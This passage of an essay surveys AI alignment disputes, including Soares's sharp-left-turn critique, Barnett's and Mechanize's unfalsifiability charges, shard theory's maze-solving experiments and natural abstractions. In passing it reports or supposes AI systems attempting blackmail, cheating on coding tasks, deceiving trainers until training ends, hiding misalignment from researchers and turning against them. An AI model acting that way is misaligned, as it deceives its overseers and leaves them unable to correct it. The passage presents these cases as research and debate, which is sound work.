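A member of the ELK project objected for a different reason, arguing that training a sufficiently powerful AI system on the tasks people can currently use would make it dangerous even if its abilities grew smoothly, without a sharp left turn. ELK is meant to help with that danger. Another commenter thought the turn did matter to ELK, because a reporter might answer honestly only while people can check its answers.

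#### Interpretability and natural abstractions

Soares supported more work on interpretability but thought it would solve his problem only under three conditions. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the turn. The system's design would have to let people aim it at a concept of their choosing. And the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding of the system to aim it in the time they had left. He doubted all three, and he saw few researchers trying for anything so ambitious.

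When a reader asked what a more ambitious programme would look like, Wentworth answered that its tools must carry over to new designs and to systems whose concepts change while they run. He said they must also tie what they find inside a network firmly to things people understand, and guarantee that no important thinking bypasses the parts people can read. He warned that understanding each of a hundred components does not amount to understanding the system they form. If it did, neural networks would not be mysterious, since a single artificial neuron is very simple.

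Wentworth's own agenda, natural abstractions, got one of the best verdicts. Its central hypothesis is that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at similar ones. If so, people might be able to find a familiar concept inside an alien system, even after the system's view of the world had changed. Soares did not believe the hypothesis in the form the agenda needs, but he agreed that proving it would remove a large part of the problem. He complained that Wentworth now spent most of his time describing human values. Wentworth replied that this had only come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky, and that he was working on how minds represent abstractions. He hoped to test his claims on existing systems and prove that they extend to new kinds.

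So Soares had misdescribed the current work on an agenda he favoured. The mistake hardly affects his verdict, which was about what the agenda would achieve if it succeeded, but it would matter to anyone using the critique to find out who was working on what.

#### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman wanted AI systems to extend their goals sensibly to situations unlike their training. Their test case used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures the expression always matched the word, so a system could not tell whether the label referred to the expression or the word. In the unlabelled pictures the two could differ, as with a smiling face marked "SAD". The system was supposed to detect both possible meanings of the label and keep them as candidates.

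Soares could not reconstruct the two researchers' view from their published writing, so in this case he printed their own words. He understood the plan to be that a system should ask people to label ambiguous examples. He thought this was worth doing but would do little to help aim a highly capable system at anything. Armstrong replied that asking was a minor feature he had repeatedly tried to play down. He said the aim was to get a system to generate several extensions of its goals, including at least one that humanity could survive, and then choose cautiously among them. Soares had consulted these two researchers more than most, but they still thought he had missed the main idea.

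#### AI services

Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI work among many specialised services instead of building one general agent. Soares predicted that either the services would be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He classed the plan as an attempt to avoid the obstacle.

One commenter thought this missed the main benefit of dividing a system up, which is that people can inspect what passes between the parts. Three conspirators are much easier to catch if all their messages have to go through a channel that somebody else reads. The commenter agreed that many hard problems would remain, but expected them to be easier to solve separately. This is a reason to think Drexler's plan makes part of the problem easier, a possibility that Soares's distinction between attacking an obstacle and avoiding it barely allows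 for.

### What is left if the obstacle is not real

Shah accepted that his approach had little to offer against a sharp left turn, but he did not expect one and was trying to solve alignment in the worlds he thought likely. He planned to make supervision as strong as possible, covering a system's reasoning as well as its results. This would miss the problem if, as he took Soares to assume, there is roughly one natural structure for general capabilities, which almost any sufficiently advanced system will fall into. But if there are several, and the dangerous one is only the default, closer supervision during training might steer a system towards another.

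The evidence for the assumption comes mostly from human evolution, which Quintin Pope argued is the wrong comparison. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and rewards rather than training anybody's goals directly, and each person's values then grew out of their experiences. Pope thought that the relation between a person's rewards and their values is much more informative about AI training than the relation between evolution and human values. He gave the first about 66% of the weight and the second about 4%, with the rest going to other sources of evidence. There are also billions of people to learn from, but only one human species. He suggested that somebody who grew up loving dogs would not wipe them out on becoming enormously powerful.

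Pope's comparison is closer to how developers train AI, since both involve a single learner responding to rewards. But no person has ever gained abilities on the scale Soares has in mind, so the dog lover example is a guess about the case in dispute. Pope conceded that some people would damage their own values if they could rewrite their minds.

A similar disagreement concerns where new abilities will come from. Vivek Hebbar had suggested to Soares that each training step could make a system both slightly more capable and slightly better aligned. Soares answered that much of the capability would come from outside training, just as human knowledge is stored in textbooks rather than genes. A commenter pointed out that genes are an unusually narrow channel for passing on what animals learn, and saw no clear counterpart in language model training. If there is none, the human case is weak evidence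 that a system's abilities will suddenly diverge from what training teaches it.

Some of the pessimism could be right even without a sudden jump in capabilities. For example, in item 19 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky claims that nobody knows how to use rewards or sensory data to point a system's goals at particular things in the world. One of Soares's readers tried to solve this problem by designing a training course for the diamond-making system. The system would practise in simulated worlds with different subatomic physics, so that it learned to recognise diamond whatever the world was made of. It would also face near-diamonds and sensors that it could tamper with, and earn rewards only for real diamond. Commenters disagreed about whether alignment would be this hard, and nobody in the exchange had a way to find out who was right. One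 replied that a deceptive system could behave well until the course was over, and that every step of the form "train it on X so that it learns Y" assumed that alignment would work. Another thought diamond such a natural concept that ordinary training would probably be enough, though human values would be harder.

Someone can accept Soares's advice without fully accepting his predictions. He asked for more people to attack the problem, and said that a hundred fairly independent attempts would give him hope even if he doubted each one. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had put in the same imaginary dialogue as Shah, put perhaps 20% credence in the sharp left turn view and agreed that researchers should aim more directly at worlds in which alignment is hard. At 20% credence, the fact that a plan ignores the sharp left turn is a poor reason to abandon it, but still a good reason to want some other plans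 that address the sharp left turn.

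## Moving targets, strawmen and claims that cannot be refuted

Soares and the researchers he reviewed often couldn't argue about whether a claim was true because they disagreed about what had been claimed. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same problem. Three failures can stall a dispute this way, and people often accuse each other of the wrong one.

- A proposal is a moving target if its holder changes it in answer to each objection, so that no single version ever has to survive all of them.
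- A critic attacks a strawman if nobody holds the version under attack.
- A claim has an unfalsifiable core if no result that anyone could obtain would count against its central part.

Each accusation needs different evidence. A critic who says a target has moved needs two statements by the same person that cannot both describe one proposal. An agenda's proponent who says a critic has attacked a strawman can usually point to something they wrote earlier. Showing that a claim cannot be refuted is hardest, because the critic has to go through the possible results and show that the proponent could accept every one.

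Vague proposals make moving targets and strawmen hard to tell apart. A critic guesses at the missing details and gets some wrong. When a proponent corrects the guess, the critic sees the correction as a change of position.

### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by a definite amount, and the astronomers who measured it during the 1919 eclipse could have found that it did not. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler. An Adlerian could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dives in to save it, so the theory gave no reason to expect one act over the other. A claim that no observation could contradict is called unfalsifiable,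 though it may still be true.

However, scientists rarely abandon a theory at the first observation that contradicts it. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet should be and found Neptune in 1846. They later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet they named Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

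Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, thought this was how research normally works. In his account, scientists treat some claims as a hard core they will not give up, such as Newton's laws. Around it they keep a protective belt of assumptions they are willing to change, such as the number of planets. A programme is progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right. It is degenerating if the changes only explain what people already knew. Lakatos allowed that people could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, as long as they were open about its record.

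On this view, a programme is open to serious criticism if its core and protective belt together imply nothing that anyone can check. Pointing out that it shields its core is a weak criticism, because every programme does so.

Reviewers can also use Lakatos's distinction to tell honest revision from evasion, by asking whether the revised version predicts something new that somebody can check. Suppose the designers of a debate protocol learn that debaters can win with obfuscated arguments, and they change the rules. If they predict that judges using the new rules will reject a set of false arguments that fooled judges using the old ones, the revision is honest even if the prediction fails. Only adding that future debaters will probably behave better would be evasion, because it protects the proposal without giving anyone a way to check it.

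Openly giving up part of a claim is an exception, because the person then predicts less than before. Christiano did this when he abandoned his large ensembles of predictors. In the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, he also said that he had to lower his goals for security amplification because of an earlier criticism.

### Christiano's free variables and Soares's imaginary speakers

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that he saw "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might have in mind. A free variable is a quantity left unset, such as the number of hours each imitated person works. Yudkowsky gave stronger evidence that the proposal was unfinished than that it kept changing. Much of his evidence for changes came from conversations, reported in phrases such as "that's what Paul was saying last time", so readers cannot check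 whether Christiano had changed a setting or had never chosen one.

Christiano does fairly well on the test for honest revision. He proposed experiments on splitting up tasks, guessed when good demonstrations would arrive, and later admitted that they had not arrived. This is a poor result for his programme, but he did not change the proposal to hide it.

Yudkowsky also warned that he was criticising "my own, potentially straw misunderstanding" of amplification. Christiano largely agreed with him about the difficulties but disputed his description of Christiano's views. So Yudkowsky was partly criticising a strawman, but most of his objections still applied. The clearest exception was his objection about exact imitation, which Christiano had never planned to rely on.

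In one place Yudkowsky deliberately used a straw version of Christiano's argument. He called the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole a "straw assertion" and said he expected Christiano to reject it too. He wanted to show that the argument for amplification needed a narrower premise, and he said he did not know which one Christiano had in mind. This was fair, because he was using the straw version to ask for the real one.

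Soares labelled the speakers in his dialogues with unusual care. One is an "Imaginary, possibly-mischaracterized-by-Nate version" of Owen Cotton-Barratt, who speaks for Truthful AI. Ryan Greenblatt speaks for eliciting latent knowledge because Christiano was on vacation when Soares last tried to understand it. A third is "a fairly straw version" of someone with technical intuitions like Ngo's or Shah's. Soares's labelling is honest, but readers still can't tell from it which lines are wrong. The third speaker is the least useful because he represents no actual person, so nobody can correct him.

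In the dialogues, one imaginary speaker observes that it is hard to separate a current system's values from its capabilities. Soares answers that this gives little reason to think the two will stay together after the sharp left turn. If he can always give that answer, no evidence from before the turn can count against his view, and evidence from after it may come too late to use.

### Barnett's argument about value misspecification

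Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes an argument that amounts to a charge of moving the target, though he did not use the phrase. Barnett distinguished between three things that people might want from an AI system: that it understand human values, that it be able to tell people, openly and on request, how good or bad an outcome is, and that it care about bringing good outcomes about. He agreed that MIRI's researchers had never doubted that an advanced system would understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. His argument concerned the ability to judge outcomes openly, which MIRI had discussed as the value identification problem.

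Barnett collected older statements to show that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fiction, and the first difficulty he listed was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. He concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had suggested, and that MIRI's researchers should probably become somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

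Barnett had also quoted Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a machine that can make any specified outcome happen. In the essay, someone uses the machine to get their mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the wish forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish shorter than the whole of human morality is safe.

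In May 2024, he added a note at the top of the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to struggle to understand or predict human values. He said the essay was about how complex those values are, which matters because somebody has to get a superintelligence to *want* everything they include.

The note does not name Barnett. As an answer to him it would be a strawman, because his post explicitly rejects the reading that Yudkowsky complains about. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks GPT-4 refuted the essay, because a network with a vast number of parameters can judge outcomes well even if human values are complex. But MIRI had also treated that complexity as a central reason to expect value identification to be difficult, and Barnett argued that machine learning had gone a long way towards solving that problem without anyone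 writing the values down.

One reply to Barnett was that alignment would still be too hard even with a perfect judge of outcomes, because nobody knows how to point an AI system at anything. He answered, correctly, that this did not affect his narrower claim. The reply would be a moving target only if MIRI had begun to emphasise the problem of making a system care about the right outcomes after language models did well at judging them, and MIRI's older texts are evidence against that. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, says that developers must deliberately build a system to pursue the intended goals, as well as making it clever enough to work them out. The same passage says that writing out people's full intentions for a machine is implausible, if not impossible, even for simple tasks. MIRI therefore named both difficulties in advance, and GPT-4 was evidence only about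 the difficulty of specifying what people want.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded part of this, saying that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. Someone else who replied to Barnett recalled telling people at an AI company, around 2021, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. That is the right kind of prediction, but a public, dated record would make it better evidence. It also came after GPT-3, whereas Barnett was asking what people should have learned since 2007.

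Barnett's argument has a weakness under his own definition of value identification, which is specifying a function that a system can *optimise* safely. GPT-4's answers to ordinary moral questions show that it judges ordinary outcomes well. But a powerful system that searched for the outcome the function rated highest might find an extreme one that people would hate. MIRI had discussed this danger, and GPT-4's answers are weak evidence about it.

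### Mechanize and the charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Barnett returned to the subject with his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. Its critics say this work will destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published that year. The book's central claim is that developers using anything like current methods will produce AI systems with strange, unpredictable preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

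Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory of how training works that also predicts something about today's systems, not for an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. If the theory makes testable predictions only about superintelligence, they wrote, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They added that millions of people used AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, caught one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because developers train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that the same reasoning could explain away any behaviour. Someone who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

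The book's claim is falsifiable in Popper's strict sense, because it would be false if people built superintelligence with current methods and survived. But nobody can run that test before deciding whether to build superintelligence. The charge that the claim is "functionally" unfalsifiable therefore depends on whether the theory makes any predictions about weaker systems.

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they consider just what one would expect if AI systems have alien drives. For example, one model tried blackmail, another regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues replied that every item on the list is recognisably human (Hitler, for instance, was a human being), so the list better supports a theory of *human* drives.

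Neither side had said in advance which behaviours would count as alien. People have done nearly everything harmful that a chatbot can do in words, so a theory of human drives can explain almost any misbehaviour as easily as a theory of alien drives can. On this evidence, the objection Barnett and colleagues raise also applies to their own position.

S.K., a LessWrong user who had no part in the book, went through the essay line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The post gives an example that would be harder to explain with the human theory, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also summarized the book in a few sentences per chapter, which weakens the complaint that nobody could tell what its argument was.

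S.K. explained the absence of plots by saying that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. This may well be true, but it also protects the core without adding a prediction that anyone can check early, because anyone who accepts it would expect good behaviour until a system could win. On whether developers can find and fix problems as they go, S.K. pointed to the *AI 2027* scenario. In it, researchers miss one system's misalignment because they cannot read its reasoning, and they notice the problem only after its successor has turned against them. A scenario can show how such a failure might happen, but Barnett and colleagues had objected to the use of imagined stories in place of evidence.

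Other replies rejected the demand for evidence from current systems. One reader, commenting on a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that some dangerous behaviour requires abilities that current models lack. The reader thought that if a person can work out how a system might deceive its trainers, there is already reason to worry about a system clever enough to work it out too. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, critics call it a toy example. The complaint is fair, because people who ask for evidence should be able to describe an experiment they would accept.

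Defenders of the pessimists have also argued that if pessimists and optimists expect the same events until the end, neither side can refute the other beforehand. But Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but not take over the world, and in which developers will observe and correct problems. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. A dangerous failure without precedent in earlier systems would count against their view.

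Lawfare noted that Yudkowsky's pessimism had stayed stable since 2022 while much in AI had changed. That stability is suspicious only if his theory made those changes unlikely. The criticism has more force against his degree of confidence, because it is reasonable to take seriously a danger that nobody can test for in advance, but much harder to justify near-certainty about it. In *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another reader of the Mechanize essay accepted its demand for testable predictions. This reader did not consider the variety of arguments for doom strong evidence against the risk, but was wary of giving doom a high probability.

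### Remedies

In his warning about strawmen, Yudkowsky said he did not claim to pass Christiano's "ITT" (ideological Turing test). The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this test in 2011. A person passes it by stating an opposing view so that those who hold it would accept the statement as coming from one of them. Barnett took a step toward this standard by labelling his summary of MIRI's position a caricature and offering to replace it with real quotations if the people concerned found it unfair.

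Passing the test shows that a critic understands a view, but the criticism may still be wrong. Quoting people does not show the same understanding. Soares quoted Armstrong and Gorman, and they still thought he had missed their main idea. The test is also hard to apply when someone is still working out their view. The person being criticized may not understand the critic either. Christiano admitted that he did not understand Yudkowsky's thinking well enough to know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder than inventing an algorithm.

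When an agenda keeps changing, a critic can try to show that a whole class of fixes fails. Christiano had asked for this kind of argument in his prize announcement, and when a commenter wanted examples, he named criticisms that had already changed his mind. One concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. Christiano had hoped to repair a flaw in it by weighting cases by their importance. Another researcher argued that the repair fails completely if a weight is even slightly wrong, which left Christiano very sceptical of *any* repair of that type. The argument used no heavy mathematics. Christiano doubted that a formal proof would convince people by itself, because they could always dispute how the prover had formalised the problem. An informal argument may not settle the matter either, because the agenda's proponent can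 look for a fix outside the class.

Two people can also look for a point that would change either of their minds. The Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, teaches this as "double crux". Such a point can be hard to find. Christiano thought that his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to whether people can split up difficult thinking, and he agreed that amplification fails if they cannot. But if experiments had shown that they can, Yudkowsky would still have had his objections about imitation. Barnett had a similar problem when he offered a bet that AI systems would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people. MIRI's researchers could have lost that bet without changing their minds about whether such systems would care about the difference.

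Barnett and MIRI might have made more progress by testing whether a model's judgements remain reliable under optimisation. Researchers could have one system search for the outcomes a model rates most highly, then ask people to judge those outcomes. If people consistently approved, the result would count against a danger that MIRI had named. If the search kept finding outcomes people hated, Barnett would have to give up the claim that models were close to providing a function that is safe to optimise.

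Soares sketched something similar for the sharp left turn. He suggested that he and researchers like Ngo and Shah could each list ways of training a system while watching for misaligned goals. He would go through their list and either explain why each method fails or find one that surprised him and change his mind. He put this off because he did not want to delay his post any longer. The exchange would have shown which methods he had overlooked, but he would still have judged for himself whether they worked.

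Fixing predictions in advance removes some of that discretion, and rival groups of consciousness researchers have run experiments this way. Betting money can make a prediction more serious. The person who copied the Mechanize essay to the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed implications. But nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so bets tend to settle questions about timing rather than the core claim.

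The two sides of the Mechanize dispute could test in stages whether a fix that works on one generation of systems still works on a much more capable one. They could choose a failure from Yudkowsky and Soares's list, such as cheating on coding tasks, and agree on a fix and a way to measure it before developers train the next model. Barnett and colleagues should expect most fixes to carry over or need only minor repair. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say how often they expect fixes to break, and at what level of capability. If they expect the same results as Barnett and colleagues until a system is strong enough to defeat humanity, their critics are right that the theory cannot be tested in time.

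## Restating a theory as separate claims: shard theory, natural abstractions and singular learning theory

Barnett and MIRI might have spent less time arguing about what MIRI had claimed if someone had first written MIRI's position as a numbered list. Some critics have done this for whole agendas, asking whether each claim is true, new, and necessary to the agenda. A claim everyone already believed doesn't count in a theory's favour, and a false claim does little damage if the plan works without it.

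### What Turner and Pope claimed

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out shard theory in *The shard theory of human values* (September 2022). They began with people and made three assumptions about the brain: that the cortex, its outer layer, starts out with more or less random connections, that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense, and that it also learns from reward.

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar triggers an innate reward, which strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those behind reaching for the pouch, and makes them more likely in similar situations. As the baby forms a picture of the world that includes juice, the baby comes to steer towards juice itself rather than the taste or the reward. Turner and Pope call this bundle of computations a juice shard. *Shard Theory*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, adds that sophisticated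 shards might negotiate with each other, which could explain why people act against their better judgement.

Turner had already applied the idea to AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward shapes a network as a chisel shapes a statue, and that the trained network need not have reward as its goal.

### Nine theses and a missing definition

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC), who was not on the shard theory team, summarised the programme in nine theses and gave his opinion of each.

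| Thesis | Response |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents consist of shards, which are computations that influence decisions in certain contexts | Agents need more detailed models, but shards may be the wrong unit |
| 2. Shards mostly care about concepts in the agent's world model, not raw sensations | Smart agents do have world models |
| 3. Shards bid for plans in ways that past reward has shaped | The theory leaves the bids and the planner unspecified |
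| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent pursues | True in part, but still a decent first approximation |
| 5. Shards that plan strategically will take control | Agency should increase, though shards might merge instead |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experiences and little on the network's architecture | Some dependence on order is likely; the evidence on architecture conflicts |
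| 7. Developers can reliably shape values by varying rewards | Possible in principle, hard in practice |
| 8. Goal misgeneralisation is not a separate problem for alignment | Separating it from the choice of objective is still useful |
| 9. Shard theory describes how people form values | A question for experts, but it doesn't match his own experience |

Several of these theses have a mild version that hardly anyone disputes and a strong version that is new. For instance, researchers already knew that a trained agent may pursue something other than its reward. Thesis 4 is the stronger claim that what the agent pursues will usually differ so much from its reward that it is a mistake to think of the agent as maximising reward at all. A reader who agrees with the mild versions can easily end up believing the strong ones.

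The alignment plan depends most on thesis 7, because developers who cannot predict which rewards produce which values have no way to use the rest. Thesis 6 makes that prediction harder, because if values depend heavily on the order of experiences, small differences in training might have large and unpredictable effects. Chan cited networks that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face by combining waves of particular frequencies. Identical networks settled on different frequencies when they started from different random weights, even though they all trained on the same complete dataset at every step. The frequencies also depended on architecture. A one-layer transformer used three to five, while a simpler network with about as many parameters used up to fifty. These are toy networks without values, so they only show that the strong versions of theses 6 and 7 need evidence.

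Thesis 4 produced the longest argument. Chan objected that reinforcement learning selects for agents that get more reward. As the training tasks become more varied, fewer substitutes for reward still match it perfectly, so training should select against agents that pursue the substitutes. A defender of the theory replied that training can only reinforce what an agent actually does. Suppose a program for playing the video game StarCraft could earn a million points by exploiting a glitch that takes 300 exact actions. The program will almost certainly never stumble on that sequence, so training won't select for using it. The defender nevertheless gave about a 60% chance that agents would care about reward to some extent for its own sake, and a 2–5% chance that they would make decisions mainly by something very close to it. This position is much weaker than the thesis suggests, and Chan could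 nearly have accepted it.

Chan's most damaging finding was that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a given agent. Without these, nobody can test thesis 1. Nobody can test theses 2, 3 and 5 either, because they describe what shards do.

Leon Lang had not read Chan's list when he drew up his own in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), which did include a definition. He separated the claims that mention shards from those that don't. Of the six that don't, he agreed with three, at least tentatively, including the claim that researchers should reason about the whole training process and not only about what would maximise reward. Of the four that do, he tentatively agreed with one, which was mostly a definition of a shard as a set of computations that were *useful* for getting reward in the past. Lang pointed out that training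 also strengthens useless actions that happen to come just before a reward. These belong to no shard under this definition, so the theory makes no prediction about them. For AI systems trained by reward, he also found the definition so broad that he struggled to draw any falsifiable, non-obvious prediction from it.

Turner and Pope's supporters did not accept that the theory was empty. One commenter on David Udell's overview insisted that "a shard made me do it" cannot explain just any behaviour. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) read the theory as a set of empirical claims about the representations that form during training. In the version Lang describes, each shard is inactive most of the time. The active shards work independently, and each adds to the score of the actions it favours. The network sums the scores and turns them into probabilities, so the probability of an action *a*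 is proportional to exp(*s*₁(*a*) + *s*₂(*a*) + …), where *s*ᵢ(*a*) is the score from shard *i*. An experimenter could test this by removing one candidate shard and seeing whether the others' contributions stay the same. Lang marked the claim as undecided and recommended looking inside some networks.

### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, separately attacked Thesis 9 in *The heritability of human values* (2022). Behaviour geneticists compare twins and other relatives to estimate how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences. They find that many values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. Miller argued that shard theory implies heritability should fall with age, because he read it as saying that genes set up a crude reward system before birth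 and experience then takes over. He also cited brain-imaging studies that found genetic influence throughout the brain, which he took to contradict the assumption that the cortex is randomly connected.

Pope replied that he had never thought genes unimportant, and guessed that they explain about half the variation in a typical trait, values included. The reward system operates throughout life, so its influence can accumulate. Steven Byrnes, whose work on learning in the brain had influenced the theory, gave the example of Alice, whose genes make her receptive to authoritarian ideas but who hears none during her sheltered childhood. When she encounters them as an adult, she finds them convincing. Her genes affect her reward system in the same way throughout her life, but they affect her politics only in adulthood. Byrnes added that "random" applies only to the fine detail of the cortex. Genes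 can fix its large-scale wiring and still leave it to learn nearly everything, much as an engineer fixes the layout of a neural network before training it.

These replies refute the claim that heritability should fall with age. They also mean that twin studies can do little to test shard theory, because Pope conceded that it does not strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Miller had treated shard theory as a falsifiable account of human values, but on heritability it predicts much less than he had supposed. Even if the theory were wrong about people, it could still be right about AI systems, which have no genes. Chan thought a failure on thesis 9 would hurt the theory's credibility without refuting the other theses.

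### The mouse and the cheese

Chan had suggested looking for shards in small networks that other researchers had trained to solve mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did so, with Turner supervising, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network controls a mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

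The team looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes split at some point. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line;
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line;
- from the fork to the cheese, in steps through the maze.

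The mouse was more likely to go for nearby cheese, as expected under thesis 1 if the mouse has a cheese shard and a corner shard that respond to different situations.

The team then looked inside the network. At a layer roughly halfway through, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that correspond to positions in the maze) were active where the cheese was. When the team replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze that had its cheese somewhere else, the mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the values came from a maze with cheese in the same place, it changed in only 11%. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse towards a spot the team had chosen. But the mouse was hard to steer far from its usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must contain other cheese-tracking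 parts that the team had not found.

These results support the mild form of thesis 1, that one network can have several goals which depend on context. They also fit thesis 2, since the network represents the cheese's position internally and acts on it. They do not show shards bidding for plans, and they provide little evidence about whether developers can choose an agent's values.

Even thesis 1 has a rival, which is that the agent has one fixed goal and prefers earlier rewards to later ones. Such an agent would care how many steps away the cheese was, but not about its straight-line distance. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner argued that the effect of straight-line distance counts against simple descriptions like this. But in a second batch of 10,000 trials, leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese did not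 reduce the model's accuracy. They also described a slightly more complex fixed goal that could explain their two firmest results, and said it deserved a fair test.

One commenter doubted that such a weak agent could teach us much about strong ones. He offered even odds that DreamerV3, a more sophisticated learning algorithm, would find the cheese over 90% of the time after the same training. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by that result. He considered the maze network quite capable, and noted that even a mouse trained with cheese across a fifteen-by-fifteen area sometimes went to the corner. A bet like this tests the theory better than more argument about definitions, because the result would be evidence about whether contextual goals fade as agents improve.

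The same doubt came back in 2026, after Turner had moved on to other work. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026) asked readers to reassess the nine theses now that language models write out much of their reasoning. One reply held that the theory describes current models fairly well, because they neither act as maximisers nor treat reward as their goal, but that smarter and more reflective systems would probably do both. The person who had asked the question noted that thesis 5 is awkward for the theory, because it may predict a time, after strategic shards take over, when the theory no longer applies. The thread contains opinions and no new experiments, but the numbered theses let people say exactly which part they expected to fail, and when.

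### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which Soares had rated well, starts from the observation that most details of a system don't matter far away from it. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict its effects from its temperature and pressure. Wentworth expects different minds to share concepts that are summaries of this kind.

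He formalised this with what he calls the Telephone Theorem, after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let X₀ be the original system and X₁, X₂, … a chain of variables, each of which depends on X₀ only through the one before. Information about X₀ can only be lost along the chain, so the amount must level off, and in the limit each link passes on all the information that remains. In a sealed container of gas, for example, information about the total energy is kept while information about the position of each molecule is lost.

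His later work describes an abstraction as a latent variable Λ, a quantity that nobody observes directly, which summarises what several observed parts X₁, …, Xₙ have in common. It has to meet two conditions:

- Given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- Λ is redundant, meaning that an observer could still work it out with any one part missing.

If somebody tosses a coin a thousand times, the coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. Once you know the bias, seeing one toss doesn't help you predict another. You can also estimate the bias just as well from 999 of the tosses.

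In 2023, Chan, Lang and Erik Jenner restated the natural abstractions agenda in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. They separated two hypotheses that readers tended to run together: that many kinds of mind learn similar abstractions, and that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Wentworth's theorems concerned redundant information, and none of them showed that a mind would learn it. Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theorems held only in infinite limits, whereas people form abstractions of finite things, and that the results depended on how one divides the world into variables. They found few experiments. They also improved the theory, often by properly writing out proofs that Wentworth had only sketched.

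Wentworth's later mathematical work with David Lorell closed part of the gap. *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different latent variables. If the parts of the observation are independent given one agent's latent, and the other agent's latent can be worked out from any one of those parts, then the first latent determines the second, so translation is possible at least in that direction. The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, which answers the complaint about infinite limits. It also connects redundancy to what different agents have in common, though only for agents that already agree in their predictions. Whether real networks contain latents that meet the conditions is still an empirical question.

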